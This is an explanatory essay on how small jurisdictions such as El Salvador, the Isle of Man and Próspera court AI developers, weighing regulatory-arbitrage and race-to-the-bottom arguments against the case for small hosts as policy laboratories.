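# Small jurisdictions that court AI developers, and the risk of regulatory arbitrage

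## What small jurisdictions offer AI developers

Some small states and self-governing territories are trying to attract companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). El Salvador has passed a law that limits developers' liability. The Isle of Man, a self-governing island between Britain and Ireland, has created a new property right in datasets. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets companies choose which country's regulations to follow. Larger or richer places court developers too. Austria has bid for Anthropic, and Singapore and the US state of Utah run test programmes. Small jurisdictions raise a distinct problem because nearly everyone who uses or is harmed by a successful AI product will live elsewhere.

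Some people who follow AI policy expect the competition among small jurisdictions for AI developers to lower safety standards. Others hope these jurisdictions will develop rules and testing methods that larger countries can use. A third group thinks the competition matters little, because developers still have to sell into large markets and buy chips from a few suppliers. These groups disagree most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

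### The basic terms

Illinois bans most consumer fireworks, but neighbouring Indiana allows shops to sell them, so people from Chicago drive across the state line to buy them and bring them home. This is a small case of *regulatory arbitrage*, which means placing an activity under one jurisdiction's law to avoid stricter rules in another. Indiana is the *host*, the jurisdiction that registers, licenses or houses the firm or the activity. Illinois is the *destination state*, where people use the product or feel its effects. If a rocket damages the roof of a Chicago neighbour who bought nothing and has no vote in Indiana, the damage is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people who have no part in the transaction or the host's politics.

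In *regulatory competition*, governments change their rules to attract or keep firms. Suppose Indiana loosened its fireworks law to attract fireworks shops, and Illinois then loosened its own to win them back. Both states might end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together, which is called a *race to the bottom*. Competition could also improve the rules, for example if Indiana instead attracted the shops with a quick and clear safety licence and Illinois copied it.

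Whether a move counts as regulatory arbitrage depends partly on the developer's motive. A developer that opens an office abroad because good engineers live there isn't practising arbitrage, even if the local law is lax.

### What a developer can move

An AI company can register in one country, keep its managers in a second, train its models in a third and sell them everywhere. Each of these activities brings its own body of law along when it moves. In outline, and with many national variations:

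| What moves | Law that changes with the move | Law that stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Company law: legal form, directors' duties, investors' rights | Rules on products, data and staff wherever the company works or sells |
| Headquarters | Employment law and much of the tax bill; local courts and police can reach the managers in person | Rules on products in the countries that buy them |
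| Training runs | Copyright and privacy rules on training data; permits for buildings and power; any duty tied to training itself | Duties tied to selling the finished model |
| Tests | Liability to people whom the test harms; permits; any relief that a test programme grants | Other regulators' freedom to ignore the results |
| Servers | Local courts' power to seize machines or demand records; rules on data storage | Duties towards users in other countries |
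| Sales | Consumer, product-liability and sector rules of the buyer's country | Claims over harm that has already happened |

Only the last row gets a developer out of the rules of its customers' country, and the price is the customers.

Training a model in a jurisdiction with looser copyright law can save a developer a lot of money. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London for copying its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped that part of its case during the trial in 2025 because British copyright law covers copying done in the United Kingdom, and it had no evidence that the training had happened there. The EU's AI Act tries to close this gap by applying its copyright duty to general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever they were trained.

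El Salvador's rules draw similar lines in a single article. *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025), issued by the national AI agency, the Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA), applies if any one of three links to the country exists. The first is establishment, through a registered address, a permanent establishment or a designated local subsidiary or branch. The second is infrastructure, which covers training, adjusting, evaluating or operating the system on machines inside El Salvador or through managed AI services from a company established there. The third is effects, which requires that the system deliberately target El Salvador and make certain decisions about residents. Worldwide availability online is not enough. A San Francisco developer therefore has no duties under these rules just because a Salvadoran teenager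 opens its chatbot. But a developer that rents Salvadoran servers for one training run does come under them, even if it never sells anything there.

### El Salvador's AI law

Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025) contains the most direct offer of legal relief. The legislature passed it on 26 February 2025 on the initiative of President Nayib Bukele. The law created ANIA and a national register of AI development. Article 19 lists protections for registered people and companies that comply with the applicable technical rules.

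One of these protections shields developers and operators from liability for the direct or indirect consequences when third parties misuse their tools. The burden is on the developer or operator to show "reasonable efforts" to meet established standards of security, ethics and operation. For example, if a fraudster used a chatbot to write convincing fake letters from a bank, the victims could not recover their losses in a Salvadoran court from a developer that had shown such efforts.

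Under another protection, research experiments and tests create no liability, even for errors and unwanted consequences, as long as nobody deploys the system commercially and the work doesn't directly interfere with users' rights. Under a third, developers who comply with Salvadoran export law and the relevant international agreements are not responsible for what their technology does outside the country. Article 19 also discourages courts from issuing injunctions that would limit the use of publicly accessible data for machine learning, but only where that use respects copyright and privacy.

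El Salvador's legislature requires anyone who uses AI commercially in the country, or uses it to decide on access to rights or services, to tell users whether an AI made or drove the decision, explain how, and let them contest it before a competent human. A company that fails to do this loses every protection in Article 19. Projects that have no commercial or public purpose and use only public data or the developer's own data need only be registered.

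How lenient the misuse exemption is depends on what counts as reasonable effort, and the implementing rules matter more than the statute on this point. The rules appeared in the official gazette on 25 August 2025, according to PwC's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnología*. They define reasonable efforts as proportionate and commercially viable measures that a prudent company in the industry would take, given its size and resources. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work, is presumed to comply unless the agency rebuts the presumption. The standard covers management procedures, so a developer can hold the certificate without anyone having measured whether its model helps a user break into a hospital network.

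The rest of the regime would also be light for a frontier developer. The Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial requires registration only for operators whose systems make consequential decisions in listed fields such as medical treatment, credit, hiring and school admissions. Those operators must carry out impact assessments that include tests for bias. Offering general-purpose models to others does not by itself require registration, and neither does training a system, as long as the results aren't used in decisions about individuals. No threshold of computing power or capability triggers extra duties. If a registered company breaks the rules, the agency first offers guidance and allows at least sixty days to fix the violation. It refers a case to other authorities only after serious and repeated violations, but it can act faster against a clear and imminent risk of grave harm.

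The agency has also barred itself from demanding source code, raw training data or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and from forcing a company to submit these to an outside audit. It can still ask for high-level descriptions, statistical summaries of data and performance figures. These limits appeal to developers that fear leaks, but they seriously limit what a small host can learn about frontier models by supervising them.

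ANIA's test programme fits the usual meaning of a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised programme in which firms test products for a limited time, sometimes under relaxed rules. A company applies with a letter of intent, a basic plan for reducing risks and a promise to share what it learns with the agency. In return it gets twelve months without penalties, regulatory feedback and a faster route to certification, and it can renew once. The statute uses "sandbox" more narrowly, for an isolated virtual environment where tests can't affect live systems. A company that tests a product on real people would be wise to consider which meaning a court would apply before relying on the research exemption.

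The two texts are also in some tension over licences. Under Article 19 of the statute, models, including their weights, may not be subject to restrictive licence terms that limit innovation, competition or research. Read literally, this would alarm a company whose business is a closed model. Under the agency's rules, however, proprietary licences are fully valid and standard commercial restrictions are acceptable. Salvadoran judges would have to decide whether an agency's resolution can settle the meaning of a statute in this way.

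The protections look most troubling for exported models. The duties to notify, explain and allow an appeal protect people in El Salvador, while the release from responsibility covers harm to people elsewhere, who have no vote there. This closely matches the definition of an externality. But a Salvadoran statute binds only Salvadoran courts. Someone harmed by an exported model in Texas can sue there, and a Texas judge would have little reason to apply El Salvador's exemption. The clause therefore protects a developer mainly against claims brought in El Salvador, which are a small share of the possible claims over a product with users around the world.

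The legislature has changed the framework around the law twice. An amendment in July 2025 dealt only with ANIA and left Article 19 unchanged. It tied the agency to the Presidency, gave it its own funds and let it borrow, invest and charge for services. In September 2026, the legislature approved special rules for "national projects" in AI and robotics, as Alegria reported in *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador* (2026). Research, data centres and AI products for the state are eligible, and ANIA decides by resolution which projects qualify. Projects already under way can join. The state can contract for qualifying projects directly under certain conditions, and the rules also cover hiring foreign specialists and simplify paperwork. These rules shift the offer from legal protection towards public money, and much now depends on ANIA's judgement. Its director resigned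 in mid-2026, according to Periódico Equilibrium's *Renuncia el director de la Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), when the agency was less than a year and a half old.

### The Isle of Man's data law

The Isle of Man's Data Asset Foundations law gives companies a way to own a dataset, without exempting them from any rules. Most countries' laws handle such ownership badly because many people can copy and use the same data at once. *Data Asset Foundation Regime* (Strandskov, 2026), a government consultation draft, describes how the system would work. A company places a dataset in a foundation, a legal entity that holds assets. Provisional registration gives the dataset an identifier but no property right. An independent accredited firm then checks the dataset against the applicant's declarations about it. Full registration follows and creates the property right, which belongs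 to the foundation.

The right covers the curated version on the register and leaves the underlying information free, so a rival who gathers the same facts independently should not infringe it. An AI developer could use the right to license a training set or borrow against it, with a public record of where the data came from. Data-protection law, copyright and sector rules would still apply, and a company that scraped novels without permission would still lack permission after registering them. Strandskov also acknowledges that the right is limited abroad, where recognition depends on each country's law.

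The bill received Royal Assent, the last formal step, in May 2026. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man Data Asset Foundations legislation receives Royal Assent* quoted the enterprise minister, Tim Johnston, who listed AI training datasets among the possible uses and said work on the detailed regulations and the register was still under way.

The island's government is open about the commercial purpose. The consultation draft lists "Jurisdictional Differentiation" as an objective, described as attracting data-intensive businesses and finance. In September 2025, Chief Minister Alfred Cannan announced a national office for AI and said governments would have to regulate the technology. He added that regulation might be an opportunity if the island could work out "where regulation or legislation can give us competitive advantage", according to Channel Eye's *Chief Minister announces new oversight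 body to seize opportunities of AI* (2025). Manx Radio's *Government working on bespoke strategy to 'address unique needs of Island'* reports that he had also ruled out adopting the EU's AI Act during his administration.

Cannan was explicitly describing regulatory competition, though he didn't specify whether the advantage would come from strict rules, lax ones or merely clear ones. When the bill passed the Manx parliament, the consultancy Comsure asked in *Isle of Man Edges Ahead in the Data Economy* (2026) whether Jersey, another self-governing island with a large finance industry, should take it as a wake-up call.

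### Próspera and the life of a promise

Honduras went further than either of these by letting a private company run a jurisdiction. A 2013 constitutional amendment allowed special zones, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs, with their own taxes, administration and courts, though national criminal law still applied. Honduras Próspera Inc., a US company, set one up on Roatán. A business in a regulated industry there can adopt the rules of one of several dozen foreign countries, or draft its own and ask the zone's authorities to approve them. The zone is better known for experimental medicine and cryptocurrency than for AI, but in principle an AI developer could also propose its own testing rules.

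Many Hondurans saw the zones as a surrender of national territory. Xiomara Castro won the presidency after campaigning against them, and in April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law that authorized them. The company responded that December by filing an arbitration claim under the free-trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. It sought about $11 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's annual economic output, and argued that the country had guaranteed investors fifty years of legal stability. In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional.

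Given this history, a developer has reason to discount any promise of legal certainty from a host whose next government may dislike the deal. The host faces a different risk, because an investment treaty can make a bad offer ruinously expensive to withdraw. El Salvador's record also casts doubt on promises of legal certainty. It made bitcoin legal tender in 2021, with a duty to accept it, then made its use voluntary in 2025 under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, as Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) recounts. The country's AI law, like its bitcoin law, is an ordinary statute that the legislature can amend just as easily.

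### Relaxing a rule or supplying one

The Salvadoran research exemption relaxes ordinary liability law, under which a person who carelessly injures someone during an experiment has to pay compensation. Article 19 removes that duty for registered projects. The sandbox's year without penalties also relaxes a rule, as does direct contracting, though that rule binds the state when it buys things. The Manx law, by contrast, creates a new right and cancels no duty. A company in Próspera can use its choice of foreign rulebook to get more lenient rules or more complete ones.

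The exemption for misuse by third parties is harder to classify. Courts in most countries have not settled when a developer is liable for what a user does with a model, so El Salvador's exemption fills a gap, and a company may value the clarity in itself. But the exemption favours developers and rules out the stricter standard that courts might have developed. Whether that is a loss depends on how strictly ANIA applies the words "reasonable efforts".

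### Who has taken up the offers

There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has registered with ANIA to gain its protections, moved a training run to El Salvador, placed data in a Manx foundation or set up in Próspera. This is only weak evidence that none has, because registrations may not be visible to outsiders. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that ANIA still had no website in August 2026, so an outsider cannot simply look up who has registered, and the Manx register had not yet opened when its law received Royal Assent.

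Some large AI companies work in El Salvador. Google signed an agreement with the government in 2023 to modernise public services and opened an office there in 2024, Global Voices reports, but both steps came before the AI law, so they cannot be a response to it. In December 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2025), announced that it would bring its chatbot Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. Bukele called his country "a testbed for innovation" at the time. The announcement contains no reference to the AI law or to any plan to move staff, servers or training to El Salvador. Of the six movable activities, this is mostly a sale, so El Salvador is the destination state and its schoolchildren are the people affected. It is also partly a test, since xAI expects the project to yield new datasets and teaching methods for use elsewhere.

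Limited internet infrastructure is a more obvious obstacle to training runs in El Salvador than the law is. The US International Trade Administration's *El Salvador Country Commercial Guide*, written for exporters, lists it among the factors holding back advanced technology in the country.

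## The case that small hosts pull safety standards down

The concern about small hosts rests on incentives, so it can stand even though hardly any AI developers have moved so far. A small state collects the fees from a lax rule while people elsewhere bear nearly all of the harm, so it has reason to keep offering such rules. Larger states may then loosen their own rules to retain their companies. More than thirty years ago, economists used a model of sales taxes to explain why the smaller state undercuts its neighbour.

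### Why the smaller country undercuts

Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, modelled two neighbouring countries of the same length but different populations. Both governments tax the same good to raise as much revenue as they can. Each shopper buys one unit, either at home or just across the border, and crosses only if the tax saving covers the cost of the trip.

Suppose the large country has 10 million people and the small one has 1 million, spread evenly in both. A return trip to the border costs €30 from the far end of either country and proportionally less for people who live closer. Both countries start with a tax of €21, so nobody crosses. If the small country cuts its tax by €1, it loses €1 on each of its own people, or €1 million. But one in thirty people in the large country would now save money by crossing, and these 333,000 shoppers would each pay the small country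 €20, about €6.7 million in total. The large country would lose money by making the same cut. It would give up €10 million and attract only 33,000 shoppers, who would bring in less than €0.7 million.

The small country goes on cutting until another euro off would cost more than it brings in. Yaşar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, restates the model and extends it. Write θ for the small country's population divided by the large one's, and δ for the cost of the longest trip. When the good costs the same to produce in both countries, the taxes settle at

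small country: δ(1 + 2θ)/3  large country: δ(2 + θ)/3

In the example, the small country's rate comes to €12 and the large country's to €21. Three in ten people in the large country shop abroad. The small country collects €48 million, compared with €21 million if it had matched its neighbour's rate, and the large country's revenue falls from €210 million to €147 million.

Kanbur and Keen also compared two remedies, a uniform tax and a minimum tax. A uniform tax set anywhere between the two countries' existing rates would hurt the small country, because it would have no foreign shoppers left. A minimum tax in that range would benefit both. With a minimum of €15, the large country would raise its tax to €22.50, and revenue would rise to €52.5 million in the small country and about €169 million in the large one. By this logic, a small host might refuse to adopt the same rules as everyone else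 but accept a minimum standard that still leaves it somewhat cheaper for developers.

Real tax rates only loosely fit the model's prediction that smaller jurisdictions set lower rates. Liu and Madden (2007), in *Bigger Countries with Probably Lower Commodity Taxes*, noted that tax made up about 60% of the petrol price in Luxembourg, 71% in Belgium and 76% in France, as predicted. But the Netherlands taxed petrol more heavily than Germany, which has five times as many people. Agrawal, Bagh and Mardan (2025), in *Sensitivity versus size*, proved that with three or more competitors, a smaller jurisdiction can rationally set a higher rate than a larger one. In their US data, the county with the highest rate among its neighbours was also the most populous in only 16% of cases.

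In Yaşar's extension, shoppers cross in the other direction if the good costs enough more to produce in the small country. El Salvador's limited internet infrastructure could have a similar effect by making a training run there expensive, whatever legal advantages the country offers.

### From tax rates to safety rules

The analogy with cross-border shopping is weakest for rules on products. A shopper who crosses the border avoids the tax at home, but a developer that registers in a small jurisdiction must still obey the product rules of every country where it sells. The analogy fits better when a rule depends on where a company incorporates, or where it trains or tests its systems.

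Lax testing rules may lead to injuries among the host's own residents, a danger that a low sales tax doesn't pose. Some companies will also pay for products approved under strict rules. A hospital, for example, may prefer a diagnostic system licensed by a demanding regulator, so a small host could attract developers by being careful, whereas a higher tax would attract hardly anyone.

In another respect, the tax model understates the problem. Most of the revenue the large country loses goes to the small country's treasury or stays with shoppers, so the world as a whole loses little beyond the wasted trips. A lax safety rule, by contrast, can cause harm thousands of times larger than the fee the host collects for it.

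### Which small places succeed as havens

The record of tax havens suggests that the undercutting is more likely to come from well-run states than from badly run ones. Dharmapala and Hines found in *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (2006) that roughly 15% of countries are havens, that these tend to be small and affluent, and that almost none are poorly governed. For a typical country with under a million people, the chance of being a haven rises from 24% to 63% as its quality of government improves from Brazil's level to Portugal's. The figures in the 2009 journal version are 26% and 61%.

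Dharmapala and Hines tested whether haven money had produced good government, rather than the reverse. They used the origin of each country's legal system, which long predates its tax policy, to isolate the part of governance that haven money could not have caused. Better-governed countries were still more likely to be havens. The paper's preferred explanation is that a low tax is worth little to an investor who doesn't trust the courts. Consistent with this, American companies' investments responded much more to tax differences among well-governed countries than among badly governed ones. The rewards were also large, with haven economies growing by 3.3% a year per person between 1982 and 1999, against 1.4% for the world.

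The finding depends partly on what counts as a haven. In a master's thesis, Flystveit and Oyna replaced the yes-or-no list of havens with an index of financial secrecy and found no clear link between secrecy and governance.

If AI follows the tax pattern, a stable place with good courts, such as the Isle of Man, deserves closer watching than one whose next government may cancel the deal, as happened to Próspera. Good government also doesn't guarantee concern for foreigners. An honest, efficient and democratic host can give its voters what they want while the harm falls on people who can't vote there.

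### Fees at home, harm abroad

A simple calculation shows how far the interests of a small host and a large country can diverge. A host with 500,000 people holds one in 16,000 of the world's 8 billion. Suppose a developer offers it $50 million a year in fees for a lax licence, which is $100 per resident. Suppose also that any harm would fall evenly on everyone in the world, and that the host cares only about its own people. It then bears one sixteen-thousandth of the expected harm, meaning the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The fee outweighs that share as long as the expected global harm stays below

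$50 million × 16,000 = $800 billion a year.

A country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, has about 4.3% of the world's people. Its break-even is about $1.2 billion.

Between those two figures, the small host would accept and the large country would refuse. For example, a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted cyberattack that does $50 trillion of damage amounts to an expected harm of $500 billion a year. The host's share is about $31 million, which leaves it with a net gain of $19 million. The large country's share is about $21 billion.

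Even a purely self-interested host should refuse a licence if it thinks the added risk of human extinction is high enough. If its government values each life at $2 million, the deaths of all 8 billion people count as a loss of $16,000 trillion, and the $800 billion break-even corresponds to a one in 20,000 chance of extinction per year. People who fear extinction from AI usually put the total risk far higher, though how much one licence adds is very hard to estimate. The calculation is therefore most worrying for huge harms short of extinction, or for hosts that don't believe the warnings.

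The other assumptions matter at least as much:

- **Retaliation.** Suppose the host's economy produces $10 billion a year, and there is a 10% annual chance that larger countries cut off its banks at a cost of 5% of output. The expected loss is $50 million, which cancels the whole fee.
- **Reputation.** Many small hosts have other business to protect. Offshore finance supplied 33% of the Cayman Islands' tax revenue in 2020, according to Laffitte, in *The Market for Tax Havens*. If a host earned $300 million a year this way, an AI scandal that drove off a sixth of it would also cancel the fee.
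- **Harm close to home.** If 1% of the harm fell on the host, perhaps because the developer tested on its residents, the break-even would drop from $800 billion to $5 billion.

Competition from other hosts can make a government less careful. If it believes another jurisdiction will take the developer anyway, refusing seems to protect nobody, and the developer's fee seems to come with no downside. When every host reasons this way, a race to the bottom can start even though all of them would prefer the developer to stay under stricter rules.

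### Offshore AI and mobile AI workers

Nussbaum (2023), a former intelligence analyst for New York State, forecast in *Offshore* that AI would follow the path of offshore finance. Nussbaum imagined a company that wants to sell election misinformation to a party in a neighbouring country, although the law in its home country forbids such sales. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from an Irish firm. It buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey, so no single government sees the whole operation.

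Nussbaum conceded that the best models in 2023 were expensive and belonged to large companies with a lot to lose, but he expected models to become smaller and cheaper and to spread to less careful owners. He compared AI with shipping, where owners register vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules. He argued that software should be even harder to control than ships, which are easy to track. He expected governments to enlist large technology companies as they have enlisted banks against money laundering, but warned that this might not work very well.

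His example doesn't depend on any of the five places having lax AI rules, so offshore secrecy would be dangerous even if every small host adopted a good AI law. The neighbouring country can still ban the misinformation, but it would struggle to find out who made it and reach them. However, a company that has to hide its ownership can't easily sign contracts with hospitals or raise billions for chips, so the structure suits small illicit services better than frontier developers.

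AI itself may make legitimate companies more mobile. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that companies stay in one place in large part because their staff have homes, schools and visas there. If AI agents do a growing share of the work, that work can move between data centres, and the company can choose its jurisdiction more freely. In Kanbur and Keen's model, this is like lowering the cost of a trip to the border. Both equilibrium taxes are proportional to that cost, so if it fell from €30 to €3, the taxes of €12 and €21 would fall to €1.20 and €2.10.

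According to the magazine, managers, shareholders and the need to do business in major jurisdictions would still tie companies to particular places, as would specialised equipment and know-how for scientific work. It expects companies to choose locations partly for computing capacity and cheap electricity. Most small islands have little of either, so mobile AI workers might go to Texas or the Gulf rather than the Caribbean. A small host gains most if the company can register there and rent computers elsewhere.

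### Who uses offshore companies today

Websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images are an early test of Nussbaum's forecast. They do serious harm and are cheap to run, often on models that anyone can download. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the industry may bring in up to $36 million a year.

The best-known offshore case is ClothOff. A 17-year-old from New Jersey sued its operators, alleging that a classmate used the service to undress her in an Instagram photo. Her complaint names a company in the British Virgin Islands, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., and two siblings in Minsk, Belarus, who she says run the service. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, judged the defendants' location the biggest obstacle to the lawsuit, because it makes even delivering the court papers difficult.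 ClothOff denies that its service can produce sexual images of children and says it blocks images of people who haven't consented.

In October 2025, without waiting for a trial, Italy's data protection authority declared the British Virgin Islands company's handling of personal data unlawful and ordered an immediate limit on its processing of Italian users' data (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*). The offshore registration did not put the company outside Italian law, though enforcing an order against a distant company is harder than issuing one.

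Most of the operators that prosecutors have identified were not in tiny havens. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited "nudify" sites. According to KQED, the complaint targeted two US companies, one company in England, two in Estonia, an Estonian resident and 50 unknown defendants. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, fined the English company, Itai Tech Ltd, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages and £5,000 for not answering a request for information. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that the company had by then blocked British visitors and had recently applied to be struck off the British companies register.

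These operators seem to want a cheap company and distance from their victims, and they can get both in England. None of the cases depends on a small state's permissive AI law. The cases support Nussbaum's point about anonymity more than the claim that small hosts are competing for harmful AI services.

The San Francisco case also gives a rough idea of how much enforcement can achieve across borders. By June 2025, Briver LLC had agreed to a permanent injunction and $100,000 in penalties, and ten sites were offline or inaccessible in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some companies that register web addresses had helped. In an interview in Mantzarlis (2026), *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, Chiu said that by February 2026 the city had served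 eight defendants, two of whom had settled. He expected default judgments, which a court gives when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three others. He said eleven sites were down, "at least in California".

Authorities have since put more pressure on the services around these operators. The US Justice Department seized domains that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In July 2026, the San Francisco city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps in their stores (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026). This approach works only where a service depends on a company that the authorities can act against.

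### Threats to leave

A small host can weaken rules elsewhere without registering any developers. Suppose a legislature values a new safety rule at $100 million a year and expects to lose $1 billion a year in jobs and taxes if a large developer leaves over it. The legislature should drop the rule if it thinks the chance of departure is above 10%, but it doesn't know whether the developer is bluffing. An attractive offer from abroad makes the threat to leave more believable, so the legislature may drop the rule even if nobody moves. Counting relocations can therefore miss most of the effect.

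AI companies do use this kind of argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Anthropic's advice to the US government in March 2025 that developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" if they could not get enough energy. Anthropic added that authoritarian regimes were already courting American AI companies. It was asking for faster permits and more electricity, which shows that a company can use the prospect of leaving to win support as well as to resist a safety rule.

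OpenAI made the best-known threat to leave a market over an AI safety law. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and later that year it announced an office in Dublin. OpenAI had lobbied against classing general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and the final Act did not do so. But that lobbying began in 2022, so the threat alone can't explain the outcome. The Act also put documentation and copyright duties on developers of general-purpose models, and required risk assessments and incident reports for the most powerful ones. The 2021 proposal had contained no such duties.

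OpenAI had already cut off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks that spring, after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It returned with clearer privacy notices and an age check, which were bigger changes than any made to the rule.

California is a harder test, because the state would have lost jobs and tax revenue if developers had left. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, build in a way to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits by the state's attorney general. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that developers couldn't escape it by moving their headquarters, because it applied to any covered company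 doing business in the state.

Legislators had softened the text a few days before OpenAI's letter. They dropped a proposed new state agency, removed criminal penalties for false statements to it and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Many of these changes followed suggestions from Anthropic. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how risky their uses were, although he also stressed how many leading AI companies California had.

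A year later Newsom signed SB 53. Large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The law does not require the shutdown capability or outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. No leading developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters out of California because of either bill.

California ended up with a weaker law than the one its legislature first passed, and nobody left. A successful exit threat could explain this outcome, but so could ordinary lobbying or a governor who disliked the first bill. The sequence of events makes it hard to attribute much of the outcome to OpenAI's warning. Small hosts played no visible part in any of these disputes. The fears were of losing engineers to other US states, products from the European market, or the technological lead to China.

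### Whether looser rules pay

Some governments give up safety rules for fear of falling behind, a bargain Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that it doesn't achieve its own aims. Any lead is short, since the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Clear rules can help innovation, because companies hesitate to invest when they don't know what they will be liable for. Weaker oversight also makes a country less secure, because hostile groups can more easily get tools for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Each country that deregulates to get ahead increases this danger for the others as well.

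This is a good answer to a legislature in Washington or Brussels when developers threaten to leave. If a rule costs developers little and a lost lead matters for only a few months, the legislature can keep the rule and risk their departure. The evidence on cost is weaker. As Abiri notes, much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found generally small effects on competitiveness, but a factory is much harder to move than an AI company's registration.

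The reply is much weaker against a small host. The Isle of Man isn't trying to beat China to the most capable model, so it can collect its fees whether or not a technological lead lasts. The rapid spread of capabilities even strengthens Nussbaum's case, since a much less careful company may soon be able to build a model that only a few companies can build this year. To change such a host's mind, other countries would have to make the lax licence cost it more than $50 million a year or offer it something better.

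## The case that small hosts are useful laboratories

People who welcome small hosts expect them to offer developers something better than lax rules. An island government may be able to write, test and correct a rule for a new technology while a large country is still drafting one. Other governments can then copy whatever works. The argument is much older than AI and comes from economists and lawyers who asked how much freedom towns and American states should have to set their own policies.

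### Three arguments for letting governments differ

The economist Charles Tiebout argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) that families choose among towns much as shoppers choose among goods. One town may offer good schools and high taxes, while its neighbour offers low taxes and few services. Families settle where they like the mix and leave towns that waste their money. This result depends on strong assumptions: families can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job, and nothing a town does helps or harms people in the next one.

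When a small state courts AI developers, the movers are companies rather than residents. Families may leave a town if its neglected schools harm their children, but a state that neglects AI safety may lose nobody, because the people harmed live abroad and never chose that state.

The best-known statement of this argument comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who dissented in 1932 when the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law requiring a state licence to make and sell ice. He wrote that a state may "serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". That was a fair description of the ice law, because manufactured ice rarely travelled far and Oklahomans would have borne most of the harm from any mistakes. But many state laws affect people and businesses in other states. Gerken and Dawson, in *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, give the example of Vermont,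 which required labels on genetically modified food sold there even if the producer had no facilities in the state.

In 1992 the legal scholar Richard Revesz disputed the usual argument for national pollution standards, that states competing for factories would race to the bottom. He pointed out that a state's residents get the jobs from a new factory and also breathe its smoke. If the factory is worth $10 million a year to them and the smoke costs them $12 million, their government should turn it away, however many other states want it. Revesz added that national pollution standards don't end the competition, because states can still cut taxes or weaken protections for workers.

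He accepted that smoke crossing a state line is a different problem. If the wind carries three-quarters of it into the next state, the same factory costs the state's own residents only $3 million, and their government should approve it. All three arguments therefore hold only if the people who choose a rule bear its costs. A host that allows delivery robots on its own pavements nearly meets this condition, but one that licenses a chatbot for export doesn't, as the earlier comparison of licence fees with global harm showed.

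### What smallness adds

Small governments often have fewer veto points, meaning bodies that can block a change in the law. In *Learning Through Policy Variation*, Listokin (2008) explained why an experiment that will probably fail can be worth trying where the law is easy to change. A rule might have a 20% chance of gaining a country $10 million a year and an 80% chance of losing it $4 million a year. On average it loses $1.2 million a year, so a country that can't repeal it should expect to lose $6 million over five years. A country that can repeal it after one bad year should expect to gain $6.8 million over the same period, because it keeps the rule only if the rule works.

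Listokin noted that a one-chamber parliament needs fewer approvals than the US Congress and president. El Salvador has one chamber and has already changed the framework around its AI law twice. But small jurisdictions don't always need fewer approvals. The Isle of Man has two chambers, and its data bill also needed Royal Assent.

Easy repeal also conflicts with what many developers want from a small host. Honduras Próspera argued that it had been guaranteed fifty years of legal stability, which is nearly the opposite of an experiment. A host that promises developers its rules will last can't also fully promise the world that it will drop those rules if they fail.

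Officials in a small civil service may also see more of each case. In a large country, an AI tool that recommends hospital treatments might involve a medical regulator, a privacy regulator and an insurance regulator, none of which sees the others' files. Deasey-Weinstein leads the AI strand of the Cayman Islands' national digital strategy. In *When the framework doesn't fit*, she says that every relevant decision-maker there fits in one room and that the government can pilot an approach and revise it within months. The territory has 89,000 people and no AI regulator, and she would rather equip its financial regulator and ombudsman to handle AI than create a new body.

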